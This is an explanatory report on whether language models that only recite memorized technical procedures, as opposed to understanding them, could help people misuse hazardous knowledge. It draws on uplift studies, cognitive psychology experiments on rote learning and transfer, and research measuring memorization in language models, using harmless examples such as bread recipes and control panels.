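# Recall without comprehension and the risk of language models reproducing hazardous technical knowledge

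## The question and the concepts it needs

Recall without comprehension is the ability to reproduce material without being able to explain it, draw inferences from it or adapt it. Suppose two digital assistants recite the same bread recipe word for word, and the cook follows it but the dough does not rise. The first assistant can only repeat the recipe. The second asks how old the yeast is and how hot the water was, explains that very hot water kills yeast, and suggests testing a pinch of the yeast in warm sugared water before wasting more flour. Both assistants would get full marks on a test that only required them to recite the recipe.

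The difference between recall and comprehension matters for AI safety because language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of it relevant to weapons. A model may be able to reproduce a dangerous procedure but not explain why a step is there or what to change after a failure. Such a model might give a malicious user less help than one that understands the procedure, or a different kind of help. How much help it gives, and what kind, affects how developers should test their models and what they should try to remove from them.

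### Language models and hazardous technical knowledge

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next piece of a text is. It writes a recipe or an answer by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, billions of them in current models. Developers set the weights through training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a large body of existing writing, called the training data (web pages, books, scientific papers), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

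When a trained model recites a recipe, it generates the words from its weights, not from stored document files. The exception is when a user has pasted the recipe into the conversation or a search tool has fetched it. Text that reaches a model this way, while someone is using it, is called in-context information.

Hazardous technical knowledge is technical information that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with biological or chemical weapons. The threshold for mass harm is a matter of convention. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the capability levels that call for extra safeguards, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Much of the relevant science is ordinary biology and chemistry, so a definition by topic alone would include a good part of a university syllabus.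 A piece of information is hazardous because of what it contributes to a harmful result, which depends on who has it and what else they have.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other resources they would have had, such as the internet. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes uplift studies as measuring a causal effect. Researchers typically give one group access to a model, withhold it from another, and compare how the two groups do on the same task. The paper calls "uplift" a misnomer because some of these studies find no gain. Uplift can also be negative. For example, an assistant that garbles a recipe may leave a cook worse off than a cookbook would have.

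A model's output has to be compared with what people can already find, because even a flawless recitation can be worth nothing. An assistant that recites the recipe on the back of every bag of flour, for example, adds very little to what the cook already has. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applies the same reasoning to weapons in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), where it compares a model's usefulness with that of the most accessible alternative, the internet. The company says an assistant might add something because online information is often contradictory or misleading, and a website cannot help in real time when someone has trouble with an unfamiliar process. Giving that help takes comprehension, so a model that can only recite is about as limited here as a website.

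The baseline also needs a date. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, suggests that the baseline for one of its thresholds be a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If evaluators instead compared each new model with last month's models, each release could seem to add little while the total help available kept growing.

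Uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance, so a test of the model alone does not measure it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices using models did much better than novices using only the internet. But the models often did better still when working alone, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

### Retention, transfer and comprehension

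Educational psychology has standard terms for the difference between the two bread assistants. In *Rote Versus Meaningful Learning* (2002), Richard Mayer defines retention as the ability to remember material later in much the same form as the teacher or textbook presented it. He defines transfer as the ability to use what one has learned to solve new problems, answer new questions or learn a new subject more easily.

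Mayer illustrates the terms with three imaginary students who read the same textbook chapter on electrical circuits:

- Amy skims it. Afterwards she cannot list the main components of a circuit, and she cannot diagnose a fault in one. Mayer calls this outcome no learning.
- Becky reads every word and memorizes the key facts. She can list the components but cannot diagnose the fault. This is rote learning.
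- Carla reads carefully and tries to make sense of the chapter. She remembers almost all the important facts, as Becky does, and she can also come up with many possible solutions to the problem. This is meaningful learning.

Becky and Carla would get similar marks on a test of retention, and their difference would show only on the faulty circuit. Experiments on human learners support this. According to *Learning and Transfer*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's book *How People Learn*, kinds of learning that look equivalent on tests of memory can look quite different on tests of transfer.

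Mayer's fuller scheme lists nineteen mental processes. Only two, recognizing and recalling, belong to remembering, and the other seventeen have more to do with transfer. One of these is explaining, which means building a cause-and-effect model of a system and using it, for instance to work out how adding a second battery changes the current. Another is checking, which includes noticing whether a procedure is working while it is under way. The second bread assistant did something close to both explaining and checking.

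The scheme also shows what a person can do without understanding. Mayer distinguishes executing, or carrying out a procedure on a familiar task, from implementing, or using a procedure on an unfamiliar one. Implementing requires some understanding of the problem and the procedure, but executing mostly does not, so a schoolchild can get through a page of long division without knowing why the method works. Similarly, a cook can follow a memorized recipe without understanding it as long as the kitchen, flour and yeast are as the recipe assumes.

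In this report, comprehension means the ability to explain, infer from and adapt what was learned, and performance is the only test of it. An assistant that can trace a flat loaf to dead yeast, and can diagnose other faults in other loaves, comprehends the recipe to that extent. Whether the assistant is conscious does not affect how much it helps a cook, so this report does not consider that question.

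*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also defines these terms by performance, but draws the lines differently. It uses "memorization" for the near-exact reproduction of a text, "comprehension" for learned associations that survive a change of wording, and "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps that adapts to the problem. Under these definitions, working out why a loaf came out flat would often count as reasoning. This report uses "comprehension" more broadly to include such diagnosis, because the cook needs the diagnosis and the distinction makes no difference to them. The paper mainly warns that a correct answer does not by itself reveal which of the three abilities produced it, which holds under either set of definitions.

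A perfect recitation can come from memory, comprehension or both. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both memorize a paragraph of German. Both can recite it, but the German speaker could have guessed many of the words from the grammar and the sense, and so relies less on memory than the English speaker, for whom the paragraph is a string of letters. Similarly, a model that counts from 1 to 1,000 need not have memorized the list. Exact recall is therefore no evidence that comprehension is missing, and an evaluator who wants to know about both has to test for both.

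### Four combinations

With recall and comprehension kept separate, an assistant can have both, neither, or one without the other.

| Combination | What the assistant can do with a bread recipe | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and comprehension | Recites it, and works out why the dough stayed flat | The text, and help in using it |
| Neither | Gives no recipe or a wrong one, and cannot correct it | Nothing, or a false start |
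| Recall only | Recites it correctly, but cannot explain a failure | The text; any explaining and repairing is up to the user |
| Comprehension only | Cannot recite it, but can diagnose the failure once the cook supplies the recipe | Help in using a text that has to come from somewhere else |

Carla, Amy and Becky fill the first three rows in that order. Mayer has no student for the last row because he holds that transfer requires students to both remember and understand the material. For a language model, however, comprehension without recall is realistic, since a user or a search tool can supply the missing text. The closest human case is a trained baker who has lost a recipe book. The baker lacks only the specific instructions and still remembers a great deal about yeast, flour and heat. In the table, recall therefore refers to one specific procedure, while comprehension also draws on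 general knowledge of the subject.

An assistant with neither ability can still mislead a user, because language models write fluently and a wrong recipe may look just like a right one to a person who has never baked. A malicious user who couldn't tell the difference would lose time and materials by following wrong instructions, which is one way uplift can be negative.

Few real models will fit entirely in one row. A model might explain correctly why yeast needs warmth and then fail on sourdough, or understand bread but only recite a pastry recipe. "A model that only recites" is shorthand for a model that, at a given time, can recite a given procedure but doesn't understand it.

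### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that a model that only recites is less dangerous than one that also understands. The argument for it is that would-be users often lack skill rather than instructions, and a recited text does not give them that skill. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, introducing their pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), write that the main barrier for an untrained person in biological work is often skill rather than knowledge. Some of that skill is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is unwritten or hard to put into words.

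According to the second hypothesis, a model that only recites is dangerous in different circumstances, for instance when its users already understand the subject. These users can explain and repair the text themselves. They only need the model to supply it, and Becky's kind of knowledge is enough for that.

Simple arithmetic shows how both could be right. Let *f* be the chance that a person gets a correct recipe, and *c* the chance that they bake a good loaf once they have it. The chance of success is *f* × *c*, and uplift is how much a model raises that product. The numbers that follow are invented.

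Suppose a beginner wants to bake an ordinary white loaf. Recipes are easy to find, so *f* is 0.9, but *c* is only 0.3, and the beginner succeeds 27% of the time. An assistant that recites the recipe perfectly raises *f* to 1 and success to 30%, an uplift of three percentage points. An assistant that cannot recite the recipe but can troubleshoot might double *c* to 0.6, for an uplift of 27 points. Suppose instead that a professional baker wants to make a rare regional bread. Here *c* is 0.9 but *f* is 0.2, since hardly anyone has published the recipe, and the baker succeeds 18% of the time. An assistant that can recite it raises success to 90%, an uplift of 72 points. If the recipe had been easy to find, with *f* at 0.95, reciting it would have added less than five points.

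The sum leaves out repeated attempts, the time a user saves, and the possibility that an expert works out the recipe from first principles, among other things. It does show where the second hypothesis is weakest. Even with a skilled user, recitation is dangerous only if the text is hard to get by other means, and the people best able to use a technical text are often also the best at finding one.

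Some risk analysts expect more skilled users to gain more. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) adopts the hypothesis that models with expert-level knowledge and reasoning about biological hazards would give moderate uplift to novices and considerable uplift to more capable groups and highly skilled individuals. This hypothesis comes from an earlier analysis and is an expectation, not a measurement. It also combines knowledge with reasoning, so it doesn't show whether recall alone would be enough.

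The developers' own thresholds divide users in a similar way. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry concerns help that enables people with a basic technical background to create known threats, while its "Critical" level includes enabling an expert to develop a new one. Anthropic has one threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and another for models that could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop something new. Recitation can contribute little to either company's upper threshold, because no training text describes something nobody has made yet. The expert in the second hypothesis, who wants an existing text, falls somewhere between the two levels, although safeguards built for the lower one would cover much of the same material.

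The first hypothesis would be weakened if people with little background did about as well with text alone as with an assistant that can explain and troubleshoot. The second would fail if people who understand a subject gained almost nothing from a recited procedure, because they would have found it anyway or could have worked it out themselves.

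## What people can do with a procedure learned by rote

Psychologists have often taught people a procedure with or without an explanation and then tested what they could do. A participant who learns the steps by rote is in roughly the same position as a user who has a procedure recited by a language model and nobody to ask about it. These experiments therefore give some idea of how much people can do with instructions alone and when the lack of an explanation starts to matter. The results are better evidence about users than about language models, which may remember and generalize differently from people. The procedures were harmless and mostly short, such as operating a control panel or setting a video recorder.

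### Three levels of memory for a text

Psychologists who study reading distinguish three kinds of memory a person can have of the same text. Suppose a recipe contains the sentence "Leave the dough somewhere warm until it has doubled in size."

- **Exact wording** is memory of the sentence itself. A reader who has only this can repeat the sentence but could not put it another way.
- The **textbase** is memory of what the text said, as distinct from its wording. The reader knows that the dough should stay in a warm place until it is twice as big, and may have forgotten whether the recipe had "somewhere warm" or "a warm place".
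- The **situation model** is a mental representation of the thing the text describes, in this case dough that swells as yeast fills it with gas. The reader can work out that the dough will need longer in a cold kitchen, although the recipe doesn't mention cold kitchens.

Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch added the situation model to the other two in 1983. A person can form one without any text, for instance by watching a baker. According to *Interleaving reading and acting while following procedural instructions* (Duggan and Payne, 2001), tests of recall draw mainly on the textbase, while tests of inference and problem solving draw mainly on the situation model, which combines the text with what the reader already knew.

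Schmalhofer and Glavanov (1986), in *Three Components of Understanding a Programmer's Manual*, found a way to measure the three levels separately. Sixty-four undergraduates who knew nothing about the programming language LISP studied a 742-word introduction to the way LISP writes data. The experimenters told half of them to expect to write a summary, and the other half to expect to write and check pieces of LISP. After nine minutes of study, everyone took a different test, in which they had to decide whether each of a series of sentences had appeared in the manual word for word. Some had. The experimenters had altered the rest in one of three ways, as in these examples (an "atom" is a basic item of LISP data):

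| Sentence type | Example | "Yes" answers, readers expecting to summarize | "Yes" answers, readers expecting to program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PSY100 is a legal atom, that concludes with a number | 73% | 76% |
| Paraphrased | PSY100 is a legal atom, which ends with a numeral | 73% | 64% |
| Meaning-changed | PSY100 is a legal atom, which begins with a letter | 49% | 56% |
| Correctness-changed | PSY.100 is a legal atom, that contains a dot | 17% | 16% |

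Each row differs from the one above it in one more respect. The paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning, so a reader can tell it from the original only by remembering the wording. The meaning-changed sentence is true of LISP, but the manual made a different point about that example, so a reader needs the textbase to reject it. The correctness-changed sentence breaks the rules of LISP, so a reader who understands those rules can reject it without remembering the passage.

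Schmalhofer and Glavanov turned the gap between each pair of neighbouring rows into a score called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(*p*₁) − z(*p*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions of "yes" answers to the two types of sentence, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A score of 0 means the reader could not tell the two types apart. Readers who expected to write a summary averaged −0.10 for wording, 0.84 for the textbase and 1.15 for the situation model. Readers who expected to program averaged 0.38, 0.25 and 1.42.

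The purpose of reading therefore affected what people remembered. Those preparing to summarize remembered more of what the manual had said, and those preparing to program learned somewhat more about LISP. In both groups the situation model had the highest score, even though they were asked only about wording. In another experiment, Schmalhofer and Glavanov had readers work on an unrelated text for about 15 minutes before the test. The readers showed no reliable memory for exact wording, but they still retained the textbase and the situation model.

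People, then, tend to forget the wording first, and someone who remembers a technical text at all usually remembers some of its meaning. A language model does not necessarily forget in that order. The experiment tested whether readers could recognize correct LISP, not whether they could write it, so it provides limited evidence about practical help.

### Reading a procedure and carrying it out

When people read instructions, the textbase is roughly their memory of the instructions, and the situation model is roughly their memory of how to do the task. Diehl and Mills made this argument in 1995 and tested it in an experiment that Duggan and Payne describe. Participants read how to complete a task, such as setting an alarm clock or putting together a child's toy. Some did the task as they read, and others only read. Afterwards, everyone recalled the text and then did the task.

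People who had set the clock while reading were faster at it the second time, but those who had only read recalled more of the text. Participants in intermediate conditions, such as watching the experimenter set the clock, fell between these two groups. Ranking the two main groups by recall would therefore have put the group that was slower at setting the clock first. Part of the difference in speed comes from practice with the clock, so the result doesn't show how much understanding contributed.

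Duggan and Payne's experiments used a simulated video recorder and tasks of 14 steps each. Participants learned some tasks one step at a time, carrying out each step before they saw the next. They learned others in chunks of three or four steps, which they had to keep in mind while they worked. They made about three times as many errors during training when they learned in chunks. But when they later had to work without the instructions, they were faster and made fewer errors on the tasks they had learned that way. They recalled the text of the instructions about equally well with both methods.

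In a follow-up with 80 participants, the computer lit up the correct button at every step of half the tasks. The advantage of learning in chunks then disappeared. Duggan and Payne suggest that chunking helps only if learners work out at least a little for themselves. Someone who follows a prompt at every step can finish a task without learning much about how to do it. That matters little if they need to do the task only once and can keep the instructions open, but it matters more if they later have to do it without them.

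Readers' background knowledge also matters. Duggan and Payne cite a 1996 experiment by McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues, who gave people one of two versions of a text about mammals or heart disease. One version spelled out how the statements were connected, and the other omitted many of those connections. Readers with little background did better with the fuller version. Readers with more background did better with the sparser one on questions that required inference or problem solving, apparently because they had to work out the missing connections and knew enough to do so. This gives some support to the previous section's second hypothesis, that a skilled user may need only the text.

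### A control panel learned with and without an explanation

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, compared rote learning with learning that included an explanation. They taught 40 people to operate a control panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The goal was always to make one of the lights flash.

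Half of the participants, the explanation group, first learned how the device worked. The experimenters told them that the panel fired a beam from a starship, a story borrowed from *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to a booster, then to a main and a secondary storage unit, and then to the beam if the operator had selected a unit and pressed the matching button. A diagram showed the path, and participants had to answer every question in a quiz correctly before they moved on. The other half, the rote group, did not get this explanation. Both groups then received the same training in the procedures and repeated each one until they got it right three times in a row.

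Of the ten procedures, two were for normal operation, one with each storage unit, and eight were for faults. In two of the faults, the operator could still make the light flash by switching to the other storage unit. In the other six, nothing would make it flash, and the correct response was to report an error and shut the device down. Participants took a test immediately after training, retook it with a request to shorten the procedures where they could, and took it again a week later.

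| Measure | Rote group | Explanation group |
|---|---|---|
| Average training time per procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 71% | 78% |
| Shortcuts used after a week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

The difference in training time came mostly from three procedures. Two of these were the first that involved a broken storage unit, and the rote group needed two to three times as long as the explanation group to learn them. Switching to the other unit was obvious to someone who knew that there were two and that one had failed, but without that knowledge it was an arbitrary string of extra steps.

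The shortcuts are the best evidence in this experiment of people adapting a procedure. Kieras and Bovair deliberately put wasted steps into four of the ten procedures. When the booster failed, for example, its light stayed dark when the power came on, and nothing further along the path could work. The taught procedure still included selecting a storage unit and pressing the button before reporting the error. A week later, the explanation group skipped the useless steps about three times as often as the rote group.

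The request to shorten the procedures seems to have confused the rote group. Their score fell from 70% on the first test to 60% on the second, then returned to 71% a week later, when nobody asked for shortcuts. The explanation group scored 82%, 81% and 78% on the same three tests. People who know the steps only as a list have no good way to tell which ones they can leave out, so trying to improve the list can make it worse.

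### What the rote group could still do

Nonetheless, after a week the rote learners carried out the two normal procedures correctly 91% of the time, compared with 98% for the explanation group. An explanation added little when the device behaved as they had been trained to expect.

Both groups had much more trouble with the faults. Averaging the published figures for the eight fault situations gives about 51% correct for the rote group and 59% for the explanation group. The scoring was strict, since reaching the right outcome with an unnecessary step counted as wrong. Participants had practised a response to each of these faults during training, so most of the test measured memory for taught responses. Only the shortcuts required them to come up with something new. This makes the rote group's 51% less surprising. It also suggests that if a recited procedure includes a list of faults and remedies,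 a user who understands nothing can still deal with some of them, though not necessarily with faults missing from the list.

The explanation did not help with every fault. When the secondary storage unit had failed, everyone in the explanation group who came back after a week responded correctly, against 63% of the rote group. In another fault, the main storage unit was working, as its light showed, but the beam itself was broken, so switching to the secondary unit was pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway, and only 21% of the rote group and 11% of the explanation group responded correctly. They seem to have reduced the fault procedures to one rule, to try the other unit before giving up. The explanation group had enough information to see that the rule did not apply, but most of them didn't use it.

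In 28% of the explanation group's errors, compared with 5% of the rote group's, the person never pressed a firing button because they had wrongly decided that the device could not work. Having a theory of the device can keep someone from trying something that would have worked.

Learning how the device worked took an average of 1,141 seconds and saved about 760 seconds of training over all ten procedures, so the explanation group spent over six minutes more in total. At a saving of 76 seconds per procedure, it would have taken about 15 procedures to make up the time spent on the explanation, assuming that the saving stayed the same. Someone with a single procedure to carry out, under conditions that match the instructions, may reasonably decide to skip the theory.

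### Finding the steps by trial and error

In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair asked ten people to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. They had to find out how to make the light flash, and then what to do when the device broke down. Five had received the explanation, and the experimenters told the five without it to expect trial and error.

The normal procedure for the main storage unit takes at least seven actions, where an action is any change to a control. Everyone in the explanation group found this procedure first, in an average of 7.4 actions. Four of the five people without the explanation first found the shorter procedure for the secondary unit, which takes five actions, but they needed an average of 26 to find it.

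The faults produced a similar gap at first. On their first run through the eight faults, people with the explanation tried an average of 9.2 actions per fault. People without it tried 23.1, many of which could not have worked, such as pressing the button for one storage unit with the selector set to the other. Their average then fell to 10.7 on the second run and 8.2 on the third, about the same as the explanation group's 8.4 on its second run. Their final procedures were about as correct as the explanation group's, although three of the five were still hesitating or making mistakes when their time ran out.

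In their comments, participants who had been given the explanation talked about power not reaching a component. Those without it guessed at patterns, such as the device failing every second time, or suspected the experimenters of changing the rules. One said the device seemed "totally random".

Trial and error is thus a real alternative to understanding, and any account of what a person can do with a bare text has to allow for it. How well it works depends on how much time and money a failed attempt uses up. On this panel, an attempt took seconds, cost nothing, and ended with a light that either flashed or did not. A baker trying to find out why a loaf is dense uses up an afternoon and a bag of flour each time, and several things may be wrong at once. If attempts are slow or expensive, or their results are hard to read, someone who needs 26 tries instead of seven could easily give up before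 succeeding. The figures are rough, because each group had only five people.

### When an explanation helps

Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only if it lets the user infer the steps for operating it. They thought the depth of this knowledge didn't matter, so even a superficial and incomplete account is enough if the steps follow from it. They gave the telephone as an example of a device that people can use without any such account. A caller who knows nothing about the enormously complicated telephone network can dial abroad, because the procedure is short and the telephone makes most of it obvious.

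They expected an explanation to help most when a procedure someone has already learned is no longer directly useful, such as when learning a new device, troubleshooting, getting a device to work despite a fault, or using it for a new purpose. An explanation also helps people rebuild a procedure whose details they have forgotten. They suggest that full experts may rarely need to reason from first principles, because experts already have procedures for most situations, including abnormal ones.

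Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, tested the condition on the same sort of panel, with 30 people in four groups. One group learned the starship story and the connections between controls and components. Another learned the same connections without the story or any account of what the components did. A third learned about the imaginary physics of the beam and the general flow of power, but not which control affected what. The last group received no explanation. All four groups then had to work out how to operate the panel.

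The two groups that knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions per situation, with or without the story. The group that had studied the imaginary physics needed 17.7 and the group with no explanation needed 24.3, a difference that was not statistically reliable. A diagram of the machine's connections, which participants could learn in a few minutes, therefore helped far more than a lesson in the principles behind the machine.

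This suggests that it helps a cook following the bread recipe to know that hot water kills yeast and that dead yeast gives a flat loaf. Knowing the biochemistry of fermentation might not help if the cook can't connect it to anything in the kitchen. A person or a language model could likewise give an impressive explanation of the science behind a procedure, which counts as one sign of comprehension, without being able to say what to change when the procedure fails.

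Later studies have also found that explanation helps, but inconsistently. In *Some effects of system information in instructions for use* (2004), people read instructions for a fictitious machine, practised with it and then performed tasks. Information about how the machine worked made the instructions harder to read and lowered readers' confidence in their own ability. It made them faster on the tasks they completed correctly, but otherwise improved their performance little.

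Billman, Catrambone and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Generalization*, asked whether it matters how an explanation is taught. Twenty-seven engineering students learned to run simulated life-support and power equipment from the International Space Station. All studied the same principles and procedures, but some learned the two together, matching each step to what it did inside the equipment, while the others learned them separately.

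The students who had learned the steps and the theory together did better on some new tasks. When asked to write a procedure for testing a valve, which they had not been taught to do, they had a median score of 15, against 5 for the others. On two tasks where a procedure would fail unless the student first changed the state of the equipment, the groups succeeded about equally often. Only one of the five tasks that involved running procedures showed a statistically significant difference. The researchers call the study exploratory, and with 27 people it could have missed moderate effects. Still, it suggests that someone can know both the steps and the theory and have trouble using one to adapt the other.

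### How far learning carries over

In the classic demonstrations of transfer to new problems, learners who understood a procedure did better than those who had only practised it. *Learning and Transfer* describes an experiment from the early twentieth century in which two groups of children threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. One group had heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes an underwater object appear out of place. The other group had only practised. The groups did equally well until the experimenters moved the target to 4 inches below the surface. The children who knew about refraction then did much better, because they could adjust their aim.

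The same chapter describes students who had learned to find the area of a parallelogram. Some had seen that moving a triangle from one end to the other turns the parallelogram into a rectangle, and the rest had memorized a formula. Both groups could solve the usual problems, but the students who had memorized the formula answered "We haven't had that yet" when they were given unfamiliar shapes.

Rote practice can also keep people from noticing a simpler method. In a set of puzzles from 1970, people had to measure out a given amount of water with three jars. Those who had first solved five puzzles by the same roundabout method tended to keep using it when a much simpler one would work, while people without that practice usually found the simpler one.

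But transfer often fails for reasons that have little to do with whether a person understands. In *Procedures are Only Skin Deep*, O'Reilly and Dixon (1999) had 24 students learn to operate an imaginary weather-monitoring device on a computer screen by pressing six of ten buttons in the right order. The students learned four tasks and then a second version of each. Both versions worked the same way, and their buttons had labels with similar meanings, such as "store" in one and "memory" in the other. The experiment varied whether the second version looked the same, with the same logo, lettering and style of meter, and whether its controls were in the same places.

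O'Reilly and Dixon measured transfer as

*T* = ln *N*₁ − ln *N*₂

where *N*₁ is the number of errors a student made while learning the first version and *N*₂ the number while learning the second. If the student made half as many errors the second time, *T* is about 0.7, and if there was no improvement, it is 0. Transfer was greater when the two versions looked alike, and greater when they had the same layout. The two effects simply added together. O'Reilly and Dixon think that a familiar look reminds people what kind of step comes next, while a familiar layout lets them repeat a sequence of positions.

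The students in this experiment were corrected after each mistake but got no explanation of the device, so the experiment doesn't show how well good teaching would have prepared them. It shows that people use surface resemblance to decide which of their knowledge applies. This sometimes helps rote learners. A cook who moves to a kitchen with the same oven and the same brand of flour may do very well on memory alone, while a cook who understands bread may fail to recognize a problem they have seen before because the kitchen is different.

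*Learning and Transfer* gives examples of people who had a skill but didn't apply it elsewhere. A group of homemakers in Orange County, California, were very good at working out the best buy in a supermarket but did poorly on equivalent problems on paper. Some Brazilian street children could do the arithmetic for their sales but could not answer similar questions in a school setting.

The chapter also discusses LOGO, a programming language for children. Its supporters expected it to improve general thinking and problem solving, but many studies found no such effect. In a number of cases, the students had not learned much LOGO to begin with. One later project explicitly taught students to troubleshoot by noticing the faulty behaviour, finding the fault in the program and correcting it, and told them that the same steps would be useful elsewhere. When those students then wrote instructions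 for other people, the share that were correct rose from 33% to 55%. Troubleshooting can thus carry over to a different task when someone teaches it for that purpose, although almost half of the instructions were still wrong.

Evidence for much broader transfer is weaker still. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of many earlier meta-analyses, which pool the findings of other studies. These covered video games, music lessons, chess and programs that train working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks. Once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found that none of the programs improved abilities outside the trained area, such as reasoning or language.

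These programs aimed to make people better at thinking in general, which is far more ambitious than teaching someone why dough rises so that they can rescue a different loaf. The analysis therefore doesn't contradict the dart-throwing or control-panel studies, but it is evidence against the idea that understanding one procedure makes a person noticeably better at unrelated ones.

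## How a language model comes to reproduce a text

The students who read the LISP manual soon forgot its exact wording but remembered some of its meaning. Language models sometimes retain the wording too, and some can recite most of a novel almost word for word. When a model can only recite a text, what a user gets from it depends on how completely the weights store the text and how accurately the model reproduces it.

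### How training stores a passage

William Blake's poem "The Tyger" (1794) begins "Tyger Tyger, burning bright, / In the forests of the night". A model in training works through these lines one token at a time. (A token is one of the pieces of text that a language model predicts, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.)

1. The model takes in "Tyger Tyger, burning" and computes a probability for every token that could follow. Early in training, "bright" may get a few per cent, and a commoner continuation such as "down" may get more.
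2. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the real next token and changes the weights very slightly, so that "bright" becomes more likely after those words.
3. It does the same at every other position in the poem and then moves on to other texts, which may partly undo the change.
4. Whenever the poem turns up again, in another anthology or on another web page, the algorithm pushes the weights towards it once more.

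Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as which words rhyme or what tends to follow an adjective. But if the poem appears often enough in the training data, the correct token can become almost certain at every position. The weights then in effect store the poem, spread across numbers that the model also uses for other text.

A prompt with the opening words brings the poem out, because each correct token that the model adds makes the text so far match the poem more closely. The chance of getting a whole passage exactly right is the product of the chances at each step:

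*p* = P(*z*₁ | prompt) × P(*z*₂ | prompt, *z*₁) × … × P(*z*ₙ | prompt, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ₋₁)

Here *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the tokens of the passage. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance will get 50 in a row right about 0.5% of the time, and 100 in a row about 0.003%. To recite a long passage reliably, a model must therefore give almost every correct token a probability close to 100%.

A language model almost never reproduces a text by chance alone. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every 50-token passage had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated word for word.

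### Three definitions of memorization

The simplest definition concerns what comes out of the model. According to Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, a passage *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if there is a prefix *p* of that length for which

*p* ‖ *s* is in the training data, and *f*(*p*) = *s*

A text in the training data is extractable if a model that always picks the most likely next token reproduces it when given the words that came before it. For example, the number in the training sentence "My phone number is 555-6789" is extractable if the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789".

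Models often pick tokens partly at random, so they may reproduce a passage on some attempts but not others. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate *p* from the product above and count a passage as extractable if *p* is at least 0.1%.

Extraction does not show whether the model needed to have seen that particular text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure this by comparing models that trained on a text *x* with models that did not:

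mem(*x*) = average *M*(models trained with *x*) − average *M*(models trained without *x*)

*M* is the share of tokens in *x* that a model predicts correctly, given the true text before each one. To avoid training new models for every text, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the data. Each text was in the training data of about 100 of them.

A recipe for pork and vegetable soup with wonton noodles was among the highly memorized texts. It scored 0.58, meaning that models trained on it got 58 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that were not. Two nearly identical reports about stock options scored about 0.04. The data contained many similar reports, so a model could predict most of one report from the others.

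Contextual memorization, which Ghosh and colleagues propose, sets a stricter standard. A model that has never seen a text may still get better at predicting it as it learns the language. Only recall beyond the best that such a model ever achieves counts:

mem = (*L*without − *L*with) / *L*without

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text, with 0 for perfect prediction. *L*with is the current loss of a model that trains on the text, and *L*without is the lowest loss that a model trained on everything else reaches at any stage. If *L*with is 0.5 and *L*without is 2.0, the score is 0.75. If *L*with is no lower than *L*without, the score is 0. Ghosh and colleagues' version of the counterfactual measure compares the two models at the same stage of training, so its score is never lower than the contextual one.

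Definitions of memorization can rank texts in opposite orders. Ghosh and colleagues trained a model on an artificial language and tracked three strings that appeared in it at different frequencies. The most frequent string was the first to reach a fixed level of recall but the last to count as contextually memorized. That string shared more patterns with the rest of the language, so a model could predict much of it without having seen it.

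Extraction is the most relevant of the three definitions for a malicious user, who does not care whether a correct text comes from memory or from general knowledge of the language. The other two matter more to a developer who wants to know whether leaving a text out of the training data would make a difference. None of the three concerns understanding. In fact, *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that three older open models were less accurate on test questions whose answer options they could recite.

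### Repetition, size and length of prompt

Carlini and colleagues carried out the classic study of what makes a text extractable. They tested the GPT-Neo models, the largest of which had 6 billion weights, on passages from their public training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They gave each model the beginning of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly. Most of their tests used a sample with far more repeated passages than the Pile as a whole, so the percentages show trends rather than overall rates.

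The models rarely recited passages that appeared only a few times in the training data, and the share they could recite rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. Removing exact duplicates from the training data reduced the share a model could recite from 3.6% to 1.2% among passages that originally appeared fewer than 35 times. It made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the procedure missed some of the copies.

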